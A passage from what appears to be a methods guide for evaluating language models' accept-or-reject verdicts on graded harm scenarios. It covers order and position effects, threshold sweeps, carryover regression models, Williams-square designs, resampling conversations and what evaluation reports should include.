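| 1–3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–7 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 8–9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model answers consistently within each order, and the order determines its answer at all four levels from 10 to 100 victims. The pooled column hides this and makes the model look undecided. The evaluator should therefore report the results for each order as well as the pooled ones. Won and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the share of locked items beside every pooled score, comparing it with the share expected by chance, and not interpreting a score near the middle until position lock has been ruled out.

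Misreading the answers can create a false lock. In one of the study's dilemmas, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the format or hedged in 26 of 40 draws, and the original software took a stray A or B in the text as the answer. The dilemma looked locked until the researchers counted only responses that began with A or B.

### Threshold sweeps on language models

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used fixed levels to measure how strongly a line of marketing text influences AI shopping assistants. A model saw two products with the same price, rating and specifications, one of which had an extra sentence, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. The researchers then raised that product's price. The threshold, which they call the *price-equivalent*, was the premium at which the model chose that product half the time.

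The eight premiums were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%. They are closer together near zero, where the researchers found most of the thresholds. At each premium, the model made 24 choices for each of six product pairs, or 1,152 choices per sentence. Each choice had its own prompt, so the premiums could not influence one another. The sentence appeared on each product half the time, and the product with the sentence came first half the time, with six calls for each of the four combinations. The researchers found the threshold by drawing a straight line between the two premiums on either side of 50%.

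The main results come from GPT-4o, now an old model, but they show that a sweep can reveal differences that don't show up at equal prices. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the extra sentence at least 95% of the time in six conditions, so the sentences looked about equally strong. But the price premium at which they lost their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. When the sentence claimed that few units were left, GPT-4o chose the product 95% of the time at equal prices, but the claim lost its effect at a premium of 1.6%. The claim about 10,000 customers kept its effect until the premium reached 12.9%.

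The ladder did not always contain the threshold. If a model still preferred the product at the highest premium, Buecheler and colleagues reported only a lower bound. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price, but price also barely affected its choices when neither product had an extra sentence. If a model chose the product less than half the time at equal prices, they reported the threshold as zero or below. The same rule should apply to the water ladder. If a model rejects even one victim, the evaluator should report a threshold below level 1 and not invent a number for it.

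Position had a large effect on some thresholds. Jev, a model that outputs choice probabilities instead of text, preferred headphones with the strongest popularity claim up to a premium of 4.2% when they came second, and beyond 26% when they came first. The pooled threshold was 15.4%, which is far from the threshold in either position. A pooled threshold can also differ from the mean of the two. For the claim about low stock, GPT-4o's thresholds were 6.1% and 0.9%, with a mean of 3.5%, but the pooled threshold, where the averaged curve crossed 50%, was 1.6%. Evaluators therefore have to specify which of these figures they are reporting.

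The contrast-detection study by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues divided its questions very differently, using only ten images for each combination of contrast level, wording and fineness of pattern. With 160 contrast levels and 25 wordings, each model gave 40,000 answers for a single fineness. Ten of the wordings changed the noun ("pattern", "texture"), ten changed the word for visibility, and five changed the sentence structure. The wording affected some models' answers much more than others', and LLaVA-1.5-7B was among the more stable models.

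Many levels with few repeats suit continuous quantities for which new stimuli are easy to generate. For written cases, a few levels with many repeats are usually more practical, because someone has to check that each version differs only in the intended quantity. Both studies support using several wordings. When Buecheler and colleagues rephrased the shopping task in four ways, GPT-4o's threshold for the claim about 10,000 customers ranged from 10.2% to 17.7%.

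### A plan for the nine-level ladder

The following plan measures the water ladder's threshold in fresh contexts and the direction gap in a smaller number of conversations. The numbers are illustrative, and the evaluator should adjust them after the pilot.

The plan uses four wordings:

- "Is this acceptable? Yes or no."
- "Is this acceptable? No or yes."
- "Is this unacceptable? Yes or no."
- "Is this unacceptable? No or yes."

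The evaluator records every answer as "accept" or "reject". A model that always said yes would accept every case under the first two wordings and reject every case under the last two. Its pooled acceptance rate would be 50% at every level, so the evaluator has to report the results for each wording separately.

| Part | Cases and repeats | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, fresh contexts | 9 levels × 4 wordings × 5 repeats | 180 |
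| Main sweep, fresh contexts | Levels 4–7: 4 wordings × 40 repeats; the other five levels: 4 wordings × 10 repeats | 840 |
| Ordered runs | 20 ascending and 20 descending conversations, 8 levels each | 320 |
| Mixed orders | 8 Williams orders × 4 wordings, 8 levels each | 256 |
| Total | | 1,596 |

1. Run the pilot and find where the answer changes. The rest of the plan assumes that this is between levels 5 and 6. If the change is abrupt, add cases with 25, 30 and 40 victims. If there is no change at all, extend the ladder.
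2. Run the main sweep, shuffling the calls so that any update to the model during the test affects all levels and wordings alike. Each level from 4 to 7 gets 160 answers. If the wordings agree, the standard error of the acceptance rate is at most four percentage points.
3. Run the ordered conversations on levels 2 to 9, with five in each direction for each wording. Leaving out level 1 gives both directions the same number of earlier cases at the threshold. Keep one wording throughout each conversation, and continue to the end of the ladder.
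4. Run the mixed orders on the same eight levels. Because eight is even, a single Williams square is enough. Its first order is 2 3 9 4 8 5 7 6, and each later order adds 1 to every level, with 9 going back to 2.
5. Save the full text of every response. Count an answer only if it begins with yes or no, and record the rest as unclear.

If the threshold in the mixed orders differs from the one in fresh contexts, sharing a conversation affects the verdicts even when the questions don't steadily escalate or de-escalate. If those two thresholds match but the ascending and descending thresholds differ, the effect depends on the direction of the series.

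Twenty runs in each direction are enough to detect a gap of one level but not a quarter of a level. Running 100 in each direction would more than halve the standard error but require 1,280 more answers. If the pilot shows that the model is saturated, the evaluator should use those calls for other stories with the same structure.

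## Analysing and reporting answers that depend on order

The simplest analysis is to count the yeses at each level, but the counts combine the effect of the case with the effect of the earlier answers. A regression can separate the two effects if the data include the right comparisons.

### A threshold that depends on the previous answer

Suppose the evaluator uses the water ladder with the question "Is this unacceptable?", so that yes becomes more likely with each level. The simplest model with carryover is

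log-odds of yes = a(x − x₀) + s

Here x is the level, x₀ is the threshold in fresh contexts, and a is the increase in log-odds per level. The shift s equals s_Y if the previous answer was yes and s_N if it was no. The shift is zero for the first question in a conversation, because the model then receives the same text as in a fresh context.

In an ascending run, every answer before the first change is a no, so the model reaches even odds where a(x − x₀) + s_N = 0. In a descending run, every answer before the first change is a yes, so s_Y takes the place of s_N. This gives

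ascending threshold = x₀ − s_N/a

descending threshold = x₀ − s_Y/a

direction gap = (s_Y − s_N)/a

midpoint = x₀ − (s_Y + s_N)/(2a)

If a is 1, a yes adds 0.3 to the log-odds, and a no subtracts 0.5, then the ascending threshold is x₀ + 0.5 and the descending one is x₀ − 0.3, giving a gap of 0.8 and a midpoint of x₀ + 0.1. Averaging the two directions therefore recovers x₀ only when the shifts are equal and opposite. If the question were "Is this acceptable?", the same shifts would give the same gap, but the midpoint would be x₀ − 0.1.

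These formulas describe each run only up to its first change of answer. With x₀ = 5.5 and nine levels, the gap for the same model can take three different values, depending on how the evaluator calculates it.

| Calculation | Ascending | Descending | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of even odds while all earlier answers are the same | 6.00 | 5.20 | +0.80 |
| Number of yeses in full runs | 5.74 | 5.44 | +0.30 |
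| Midpoint at the first change | 5.18 | 5.98 | −0.80 |

The count from full runs gives a smaller gap because the curve is shallow. Runs in both directions contain both yeses and noes near the threshold, and their shifts partly cancel. The first change gives a negative gap because the stopping rule alone contributes about −1.5 levels on this ladder. An evaluator who reports a gap therefore has to say how it was calculated.

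Answers from shared conversations can't determine the threshold x₀ on their own. A threshold of 5.5 with shifts of +0.3 and −0.5 predicts the same answers from the second turn on as a threshold of 5.6 with shifts of +0.4 and −0.4. Telling them apart requires answers to questions asked without any conversation history.

### Evidence that earlier answers shift the curve

The same kind of model fits human perception. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014), in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, analysed 187,051 trials from 22 people who detected faint lights, patterns or sounds. In their model, the previous seven responses and stimuli could shift the curve. History had a significant effect in 19 of the 22 people, but removing this effect lowered the estimated thresholds by only 3% on average.

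As in the shuffled water ladder, random order left the thresholds almost unchanged and made the curve only slightly flatter. The loss of slope is roughly π/16 times the variance of the shifts. For one observer, whose shifts had a standard deviation of 0.52, this formula predicts a 5.3% change in threshold, and the measured change was 4%. In an ascending run, the answers before the first change are all the same, so their shifts don't cancel and the direction gap can still be large.

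The average threshold can also be stable in the method of limits. *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* reports simulations based on one ferret's responses to sounds, in which adding dependence between trials changed the average threshold by only 0.3 decibels. Such an average can hide a difference between ascending and descending series.

The logistic model assumes that the previous answer moves the curve without changing its slope. Braun, Urai and Donner (2018), in *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices*, fitted one curve to the trials that followed one answer and another to the trials that followed the other. If the curves are parallel, the horizontal distance between them is the effect of the previous answer. Fründ and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the curve's position changed more than its slope in 35 of 44 cases.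 An evaluator can check the assumption in the same way, using the conversations with mixed orders.

Braun and colleagues also tested whether a predictable sequence of stimuli could lead the regression to estimate false carryover. They simulated observers without memory, gave them the same sequences as the real participants, and fitted the same model to the simulated answers. The estimated effects of history were not significantly different from zero. An evaluator can run a similar check on a ladder by drawing answers at random from the fresh-context probabilities, arranging them in the orders of the real conversations, and fitting the regression. If the regression then shows carryover, the cause must be the design or the shape of the fitted curve.

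### Li and Ding's model of a judge

In Li and Ding's model of accept-or-reject verdicts, the quality of a proposal takes the place of a(x − x₀). The baseline is a verdict that follows a rejection, so the coefficient for the previous verdict corresponds to s_Y − s_N.

In the statistical model of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, the term for a batch's leniency had a variance of 1.173. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch would have a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient, and a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation less lenient.

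Only batches need a separate term for the first proposal. In a conversation with one case per turn, the first answer belongs with the fresh-context baseline.

Standard software for mixed models, which are regressions with effects that vary randomly between groups, can estimate all these quantities by maximum likelihood. The model includes the earlier verdicts as additional predictors.

### When averages rank items correctly

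Many evaluators don't fit a model. They shuffle the items in each batch, calculate how often the judge accepts each one, and rank the items by these averages. Li and Ding proved that this identifies the best item, given enough batches, if the judge's memory extends back only one verdict and the best item's expected acceptance rate is far enough above the runner-up's. The required difference is

|b| / (V · (1 − tanh(|b|/4))²)

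where b is the effect of the previous verdict and V is the number of items. With Gemini's estimate of b = −0.529, it is 2.3 percentage points for 30 items and 11.7 for six. It allows for the fact that no item can follow itself, so each item has slightly different predecessors. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and averages may also rank closer items correctly.

A Williams square balances each item's positions and predecessors, which makes the averages less variable. Li and Ding simulated this benefit with six items, one of which was better than the rest. To keep the task about equally hard as the number of batches grew, they reduced the better item's advantage from 1.14 in log-odds with six batches to 0.66 with 18. The table shows how often each method identified the best item when the simulated judge used the coefficients estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5.

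| Batches | Averages, random orders | Averages, Williams square | Fitted model, random orders | Fitted model, Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% | 49.6% | 49.0% |
| 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% | 50.9% | 52.3% |

The square improved the averages by one to three percentage points but made no consistent difference to the fitted model, which already accounts for position and the previous verdict. With Gemini's coefficients, it did not help the averages either. The square helps only when acceptance rates differ between positions, and Claude's differ mainly because it accepts the first item so readily, which matters less when there are more items.

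### Why averages can mislead when groups are compared

Averages are less reliable for comparing groups of items, such as the outputs of two systems, because the logistic curve is not a straight line. The same change in log-odds changes a probability more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

Suppose the context raises the log-odds of acceptance by 1 half of the time and lowers them by 1 the other half. An item at log-odds 2 would have an 88.1% chance of acceptance without these shifts. With them, its chance is 95.3% half of the time and 73.1% the other half, an average of 84.2%. An item at log-odds 0 still averages 50%. The difference between the two items therefore shrinks from 38.1 to 34.2 percentage points, although their qualities have not changed.

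When groups are compared, the same curvature can make a difference in spread look like a difference in quality. Suppose one group has items at log-odds 1 and −2, and another has two items at −0.5, so both have a mean of −0.5. Without an order effect, the judge would accept 42.5% of the first group and 37.8% of the second. Averaged over context shifts of +1 and −1, the rates would be 42.4% and 40.2%. The curve creates the difference between the groups, and carryover reduces it in this example.

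Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same mean log-odds but standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.11. A test based on average acceptance rates wrongly found a difference between the groups in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. More batches made the problem worse because they reduced random error but not the difference in average acceptance rates. At 150 batches, the more varied group had the higher average acceptance rate in 98.1% of simulations with random orders and 98.5% with Williams squares. The standard test from the fitted model had an error rate close to the intended 5% throughout.

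Whether the average is wrong depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its mean log-odds. If the evaluator instead wants to know how many items from each group the judge would accept, the acceptance rate is the right measure, as long as the test reproduces the context in which the judge will work.

Evaluators who use a ladder usually want to compare thresholds. Suppose two models have the same threshold for accepting the repair delay, level 7.5, but the first has a steep curve (β = 0.5) and the second a shallow one (β = 2). In fresh contexts, the first would accept 78% of the nine cases on average and the second 72%. Comparing these percentages would suggest that the first model tolerates more harm, although their thresholds are identical.

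#### A test against human judgments

Li and Ding also compared the two approaches on real verdicts. Two statistical methods, GNC-lasso and the graphical lasso, had each picked pairs of related terms from statistics papers. Three judges said whether each of 30 pairs was meaningful, working through them in 160 shuffled batches. Of these pairs, 15 had been found only by GNC-lasso and 15 only by the graphical lasso. A positive difference favours GNC-lasso, as an earlier human evaluation did.

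| Judge | Difference in acceptance rate (percentage points) | Difference in mean log-odds from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2, significant | +2.30, significant |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7, not significant | +1.16, significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8, significant | −0.18, not significant |

The fitted model's results never significantly contradicted the human evaluation, but the averages did for Gemini. However, the evaluation is not an independent standard, because it comes from the 2020 paper that introduced GNC-lasso, and Li co-wrote that paper. Gemini also gave the same verdict every time on 60% of the pairs. For these pairs, the data don't limit how extreme the log-odds can be, so the estimated group means depend partly on the statistical assumptions that keep the log-odds finite.

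### Separating level from position

In a strictly ordered run, the level and the number of earlier turns change together. Suppose each turn adds p to the log-odds of a yes, whatever the earlier turns contain. At turn j, the model becomes

log-odds of yes = a(x − x₀) + s + p(j − 1) + u

where u is the leniency of that conversation. In an ascending run from level 1, j equals x, so the log-odds rise by a + p with each level. If this sum is 1.1, the effect of the level could be 1.0 and that of position 0.1, or the other way round. In a descending run, the turns count upward while the levels go down, so the slope is a − p. Using both directions therefore separates a from p if position has the same linear effect in each.

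The previous answer is also strongly correlated with the level. If a model always changes its answer between levels 5 and 6, every case up to level 6 in an ascending run has the same previous answer, and every later case has the opposite one. The regression can then barely separate the effect of the previous answer from the effect of the case itself.

Mixed orders and fresh contexts solve both problems. The evaluator can fit all the data together, setting s, p and u to zero for answers from fresh contexts. The evaluator can then add a term for direction to test whether ascending and descending runs still differ after accounting for the previous answer and position. If they do, the steady progression or the earlier cases themselves may have affected the verdicts.

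### Memory longer than one answer

The effects of older answers can add up in an ordered run. After three acceptances in a row, a calculation using only Claude's coefficient for the latest verdict would miss 40% of the shift. Older trials also influence people. In the perception data, the latest trial accounted for 55.6% of the total influence of past trials.

Li and Ding found that a model with one previous verdict was accurate enough for comparing groups even when the simulated judge remembered three. With 150 batches, its false-positive rate was 5.5%, compared with 6.5% for a model that included all three. One previous answer may not be enough to predict a direction gap, however, because groups in shuffled batches have similar histories, while ascending and descending runs have opposite ones. The evaluator should add earlier answers to the regression and check whether they improve its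 predictions for new conversations.

A simpler model can predict average behaviour without capturing this memory. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reconsider their answers to maths questions. They described the changes with two probabilities, one for switching from right to wrong and one for the reverse. After nine requests to "think again", the predicted accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano and within 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a ladder, the probability of switching depends on the level, so two fixed probabilities are not enough.

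### Levels with unanimous answers

If a model says yes to a case all 20 times, its log-odds have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Log-odds of 5 give the 20 yeses a probability of 0.874 and log-odds of 10 give them 0.999, so a larger value always fits slightly better. Li and Ding handle this with a prior, an assumption made before the analysis that extreme values are less plausible.

Unanimous levels are less of a problem on a ladder if the evaluator fits one straight line in log-odds, because the levels with mixed answers determine its slope. If every level is unanimous, a prior will still produce a slope, but that slope will mostly reflect the prior. The evaluator can check this by repeating the analysis with a weaker prior, and should report a bracket for the threshold if the result changes substantially.

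### Resampling whole conversations

Answers in one conversation are not independent, so 40 runs of eight answers are not 320 separate observations. *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior* (Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann, 2011) showed by simulation that ignoring such dependence can make the confidence intervals for a psychometric function too narrow, and that collecting more trials does not fix this.

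In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analysed 202 conversations between people and language models. Schessl found 65 significant associations between features of the turns and labels such as manipulation when treating every turn as independent, but 30 of them were no longer significant after allowing for dependence between turns. One user contributed 79.1% of the data, and only 0% to 5.3% of associations lost significance in three public collections of human dialogue, so the size of the problem varies.

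The usual solution is a bootstrap that keeps each conversation intact:

1. Draw ascending runs at random from the data, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. Do the same with the descending runs.
3. Calculate the direction gap from these runs.
4. Repeat the process several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

The bootstrap works poorly with few conversations. In Li and Ding's simulations, the bootstrap test of the fitted model had an error rate of 18.2% with 30 batches and between 6.0% and 8.2% with more. An interval from 20 runs in each direction may therefore be too narrow.

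When bootstrapping Williams squares, the evaluator has to resample whole squares, because resampling individual conversations destroys their balance. The plan for the water ladder contains only four squares, one for each wording, so random shuffles are the better choice if the evaluator wants a bootstrap interval for the mixed orders.

The unit also depends on how broad the conclusion is meant to be. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Resampling conversations about the water company gives an interval for that story. The evaluator has to resample the stories too to draw a conclusion about such delays in general, keeping all the runs of each story together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors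 for questions that come in related groups. If the answers in a group are perfectly correlated, this method counts the group as a single observation.

### What to report

A report should let readers repeat the test and see how much the result depends on the analysis. The model's name and temperature are not enough. In preparing *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), researchers ran a case at temperature 0 and got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day, then the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) lists the access date for every batch because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

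When software fails to read an answer, the error can also look like a result. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which corrects an earlier version of the study, reports that 980 of one model's 1,500 confidence scores were a default value of 50 inserted by the software. Suppose every ascending run on the water ladder contains one unclear answer and the descending runs contain none. Counting the unclear answers as yes instead of no would change the direction gap by a full level. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends reporting the share of readable answers for each condition, not just for the model as a whole.

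Reading the probabilities of the first token does not avoid this problem. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied models that judged which of two responses was better. Three Qwen3 models did not begin their answer with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. Across all pairs where a model did not begin with a verdict, swapping the two responses changed the verdict inferred from the first token in 89.7% of cases, compared with 47.5% for the verdict the model wrote out. Much of the apparent order effect on these pairs therefore came from the method of reading the verdict.

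For an evaluation on a ladder, the report should include:

- the rule that produced each order, the random seeds and the orders themselves
- which earlier cases, answers and reasoning the model received at each turn
- the stopping rule, and whether thresholds come from full counts, first changes or a fitted model
- the number of answers and the share of yeses at each level, separately for ascending, descending and mixed orders
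- the direction gap with its interval, the number of conversations and the unit of resampling
- the threshold and the share of yeses at each level in fresh contexts, with the same wording and settings
- the number of unclear answers at each level and in each direction, and how the analysis treated them
- the exact model version, the provider, the settings and the dates of all runs
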